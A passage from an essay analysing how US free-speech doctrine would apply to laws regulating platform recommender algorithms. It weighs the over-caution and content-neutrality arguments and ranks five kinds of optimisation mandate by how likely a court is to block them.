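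Keller also expects platforms to be overly cautious if they are liable for promoting illegal posts. Suppose 100 posts in 10,000 are illegal, and a detector flags 90% of them and 2% of the lawful ones. A platform that demoted every flagged post would demote 90 illegal posts and 198 lawful ones.

The best answer to her first argument is that the right to speak doesn't include a right to have an algorithm recommend what you say. Cobbe and Singh (2022), in Verfassungsblog's *Regulating Recommending*, see little harm in a conspiracy video that ten people watch, but a serious problem if a recommender shows it to 10 million. They call the free-speech concerns about regulating recommendations "arguably less serious" than those about regulating users' posts. To limit mistakes, they would have platforms keep recommending a post when it's unclear how to classify it.

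This is a good reason to treat demotion more leniently than deletion, but it leaves open who decides what to demote. Cobbe and Singh would make platforms exclude "dangerous conspiracy theories" from recommendations. If a company repeatedly failed to do so, they would ban it from recommending users' posts at all. A company facing that penalty would probably exclude uncertain cases too, as Keller predicts.

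Keller's argument is much weaker against rules that ignore content, and she is more hopeful about those. One example is a "circuit breaker" that slows any post once it spreads too fast. She also sees promise in privacy and competition law that would give users more control. But rules that ignore content can still favour those in power. A government with friendly television channels would lose little from a circuit breaker, while its opponents might depend on a protest video going viral.

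### The five kinds of rule, from least to most exposed

The table ranks the five kinds of optimisation mandate by how likely an American court would be to block a typical example.

| What the law sets | Example | Legal exposure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's choice | A feed without profiling, as in the DSA | Lowest | The platform can keep its own feed as the default |
| Inputs | California's limits on using minors' data | Fairly low | Nobody has to judge the posts, but the appeal isn't over |
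| Objective | The Illinois bill on long-term user value | Moderate | The state replaces the company's goal, though users' preferences define the new one |
| Process | A duty to reduce children's exposure to harmful material | High | The company has to judge posts by the state's standard |
| Result | A cap on weight-loss videos | Highest | The rule names a subject |

Courts have already blocked a process rule like the one in the table. It was part of a different California law on designing services for children, and the Ninth Circuit refused to revive it, Legal Newsline reports. Courts may also block duties to inform the public. Davila blocked a part of SB 976 that required companies to disclose how many minors used their services. NetChoice is suing over New York's mental-health warning labels, arguing that the state is forcing companies to repeat its message, according to Law360's *NetChoice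 Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

A rule's wording can matter more than its type. The limit in Meta's housing settlement is a rule about results, but it measures who saw an advert, regardless of its content. A duty to reduce compulsive use at night would be safer than a duty to reduce harmful posts. An objective that favoured "credible sources" would be much riskier than one based on users' survey answers.

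### Rules that only look neutral

If a law allowed no more than five videos on any one topic in every 20, a teenager who had been getting 12 weight-loss videos would get at most five, but someone learning the guitar who had been getting 12 lessons would also be limited to five. The legislature could spare the guitarist by applying the limit only to topics such as "body image". Somebody would then have to decide whether a "what I eat in a day" video by an athlete, a person with diabetes or someone recovering from anorexia was about body image.

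The general limit would probably face intermediate scrutiny, and the narrower one strict scrutiny. But the general limit burdens far more harmless speech, and a rule fails intermediate scrutiny if it is substantially broader than necessary. A legislature that broadens a rule to avoid strict scrutiny could therefore make it too broad to pass intermediate scrutiny.

Even if a rule's text is neutral, the government's reasons for it can also make it content-based. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that strict scrutiny applies to a law that the government can't justify without referring to what the speech says. A ban on optimising for viewing time treats all videos alike, but the Commission's case for one relies on evidence about videos on particular subjects, such as sadness and body image. If an American state used the same evidence, TikTok would argue that the state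 really objected to those subjects.

California avoids this problem by arguing that personalised feeds are habit-forming whatever they show. A state that makes the same argument will need evidence that ranking itself causes compulsive use, and the experiments so far provide little.
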